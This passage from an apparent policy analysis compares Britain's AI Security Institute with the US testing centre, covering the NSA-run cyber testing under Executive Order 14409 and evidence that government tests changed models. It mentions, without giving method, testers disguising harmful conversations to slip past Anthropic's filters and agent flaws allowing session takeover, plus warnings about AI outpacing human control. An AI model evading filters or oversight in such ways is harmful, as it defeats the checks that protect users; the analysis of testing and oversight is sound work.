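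Scale's researchers were more surprised by which questions the models refused. They had expected models to refuse questions with high risk and little benefit and to answer those with low risk and high benefit, but they found no such pattern. Models usually answered a question even when they identified a possible harmful use for it.

DualChem is a good example of how to publish results without compromising a test, because Scale released the overall scores but kept the questions private so that developers couldn't train models on them. But the partnership took 20 months to produce its first benchmark, long enough for several generations of models to be released and replaced. Meta also bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so the centre should have someone without a stake in the results check how Scale scores Meta's models.

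The centre still publishes advice on methods. On 24 November it released a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help that a model gives someone beyond what they could already do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February. Such guides help other testers do better work, but a hospital or a member of Congress can't learn from them whether a particular model is dangerous.

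### How Executive Order 14409 works

The order gave three departments 60 days to design a testing system: the Treasury, the Defense Department acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out roughly this process:

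1. Officials build a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building reaches that level.
3. The NSA's director makes the decision after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Defense Department.
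4. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the first outside partners receive the model.
5. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They might include companies that run critical infrastructure, which could use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses.

Each step is voluntary for the developer, and the order explicitly rules out turning the process into a licence. It sets no minimum period of access. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, says that a May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. The signed version also added the commerce secretary to the people the three departments must consult on the system's design.

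That addition gives the US centre a small role through its parent, NIST. But the NSA's director doesn't have to consult NIST when deciding which models count. The order therefore gives the government's main public testing body only a marginal role in its most important testing programme.

The tests also cover only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not qualify, so the US centre and its partners would have to catch it under their separate agreements. The Congressional Research Service also warns that a major developer might decline to take part, or that the review might be too short to find a problem. The order provides no new money.

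Because the rules are secret, outsiders know little about how the system works in practice. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but didn't say which companies were taking part. The public doesn't know how many models have gone through the process or whether any failed.

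### Should an intelligence agency run the tests?

There are good reasons to involve the NSA. It breaks into foreign networks and defends American ones, so it knows which attacks work against real targets and which weaknesses remain secret. A test built on that knowledge would be more realistic than a set of competition problems. The agency also employs skilled hackers with security clearances. Its staff have already judged a frontier model's hacking attempts by reading transcripts from the o1 test.

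The NSA also has secure buildings and computers that a new institute would need years to acquire. But the Congressional Research Service notes that gathering sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems could attract attackers.

AISI recruits from the intelligence services, which shows that a government can get much of their expertise without putting them in charge of testing. AISI can then publish its less sensitive findings under its own name. But its staff may not see everything GCHQ knows, and outsiders can't judge how much this weakens its tests.

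The NSA has another interest in the models it assesses, because an AI system that finds weaknesses in software is useful for spying. Three days after signing the order, President Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the best models widely available to their own staff. The NSA may therefore want early access for reasons unrelated to testing, which would give it a motive to set a low threshold. But it doesn't sell AI, so it has no commercial reason to let a dangerous model through.

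Liu's objection, written for the Federation of American Scientists, is more about mistakes than motives. The same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside the process has the technical knowledge to notice an error. If the NSA's test software had a formatting fault like the one the US centre found when it tested o1, a dangerous model might score too low, avoid the 30-day review, and go to its first partners without any independent check.

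Liu proposes giving this checking role to federally funded research and development centres. These are organisations that universities and nonprofits run for the government under long-term contracts. The proposal names four candidates:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

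All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity and have existing relationships with the agencies involved. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. They already have cleared staff and secure facilities, and they can generally pay more than the civil service. Officials would still make the final decision, much as they do when outside assessors examine cloud computing services for the government. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing which partners get early access, because the order gives none.

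The proposal would catch more errors, and it would cost less than building a new laboratory, but it would do less to make the checks independent of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors. A research centre that relied on the department for most of its income might hesitate to say that the NSA had set the wrong threshold. Congress could reduce that pressure by having another body, such as NIST, select and pay the assessor for each review.

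Time is another difficulty. If an outside assessor started after the NSA had finished, running automated tests and then probing a worrying model by hand could take more than half of the 30 days on AISI's 2024 timetable. The assessor would save time by checking the benchmark in advance and then repeating only a sample of the tests on each model.

### Have government tests changed models?

AISI and its supporters often point to the number of problems it has found. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite "dozens of vulnerabilities" discovered before release, a figure from the annual report of AISI's parent department. The figure therefore comes from the government that funds AISI, and it doesn't show how serious the problems were or how many the developers fixed.

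The developers' statements are better evidence, because companies gain little from exaggerating the flaws in their products. Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of their work with the institutes in September 2025. Anthropic said that government testers had found a way to disguise harmful conversations so that its filters missed them, and that it had redesigned the protection instead of blocking only that method. OpenAI said the US centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker could have combined these flaws with other methods to take control of a user's session. The company said it had fixed both within one business day of the report.

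| Claim | Who makes it | Has a developer confirmed it? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities before release | The British government | Only some cases |
| Tests led Anthropic to redesign part of its safeguards | Anthropic | Yes |
| Tests led OpenAI to fix flaws in ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI | Yes |
| A test delayed or stopped a release | Neither institute | No |

These accounts show that the testing is useful, but both companies had invited the testers in and could choose what to report. A developer is more likely to describe a flaw it fixed than one it chose not to fix. The confirmed changes also concern safeguards, which a company can improve without losing much revenue. Asking a developer to postpone a profitable launch would be a harder test of an institute's influence.

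Government testing may have delayed some launches without the public knowing. The institutes give developers their first findings confidentially, and a company that postponed a launch by a week might never explain why. The government's order to Anthropic to suspend access to a model may not count as a delay caused by testing, because the Congressional Research Service doesn't connect the order to a test.

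The evidence is clearer that AISI's results have influenced its own government. In April 2026, ministers wrote to business leaders about the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks. WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* links the warning to AISI's finding that Mythos was much better at attacks than any model the institute had tested before. Companies that heeded the letter may have been better prepared.

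AISI had its biggest political effect with a four-page letter it sent Burnham on 29 November about companies' use of AI to build their next models (AI Security Institute, 2026). AISI wrote that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but stressed that it was highly uncertain about this. Burnham read from the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, and the government then published it.

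Part of the evidence came from AISI's own tests of the length of hacking task a model can complete by itself. That length had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it was doubling in under five, and the strongest models since then had improved faster still, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026). Annual growth had therefore risen from almost threefold to more than fivefold. AISI could measure this change only because it had been running comparable tests for years.

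Burnham responded with four principles for international talks, which Britain will lead when it takes over the G20 presidency. According to the transcript published by committee member Byrne (2026) in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the first is that people must stay in control of AI and be able to intervene when it goes wrong. Burnham also wants developers to be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and he wants independent experts to check their work, possibly from inside the companies. The last principle is that AI should serve the public good.

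The letter was one of several influences on Burnham. He said he had also talked to other leaders and to AI companies, some of which had told him that governments needed to intervene. A major cyberattack on Britain's welfare department had just made the subject urgent. AISI has the prime minister's attention, but his principles don't include a legal power for it to test models, so it still has to ask Anthropic's permission.

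The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, also published as a companion guide for the public, explains how AI systems already write code and run experiments for their developers, while people still set research priorities and judge the results. It gives reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up. The US centre has the expertise to write a similar guide, and American companies do most of the work it would describe.

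### Why the comparison has limits

Two institutes can't show which conditions make an evaluator succeed, because too many things differ between them at once.

| | AISI | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Founding law | None | None |
| Power to demand models | None | None |
| Governing party since its founding | Conservative, then Labour | Democratic, then Republican |
| Annual budget | About eight times the US centre's | Up to $10 million |
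| Most leading developers based in its country | No | Yes |
| Role of intelligence agencies | Supply some of its staff | Run a separate, classified testing system |
| Reports on individual models | Continue | Stopped in June 2026 |

The similarities rule out some simple explanations. A founding law might have protected the US centre, but AISI has done well without one. AISI also wasn't silenced by dropping "safety" from its name or by a change of governing party, although British parties disagreed about the institute less than American ones did.

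It is much harder to tell which of the institutes' differences mattered. AISI has more money, steadier political support and fewer competing bosses, and each could plausibly have helped it recruit. Rost's ratings of AISI and five other arrangements for governing AI have the same problem. The arrangements that oversee the most capable systems also tend to have the weakest powers, so six cases can't show whether the systems' capability or the weak powers cause the trouble. The ratings are also one person's judgement. Rost gives AISI a failing mark for its ability to correct or stop a dangerous model. That is fair, since AISI has no such power, but the Anthropic engineers who rebuilt their filters might find it harsh.

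Secrecy also distorts the comparison, because AISI publishes much of its work and the NSA doesn't. Although America's public testing body has become weaker, the American government as a whole may now know more about frontier models than the British government does. That knowledge would help the president decide whether to restrict a model, but it would do little for a bank or a foreign government deciding whether to trust one.

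The two countries also need different things from a testing body. Britain has few frontier developers and little power over American ones, and AISI gets much of its influence from publishing work that other people trust. The US government can put pressure on a developer directly, as Anthropic found when it had to suspend access to its model. A president therefore has less need for a public report to get a company's attention, and may see little benefit in letting the US centre publish one.
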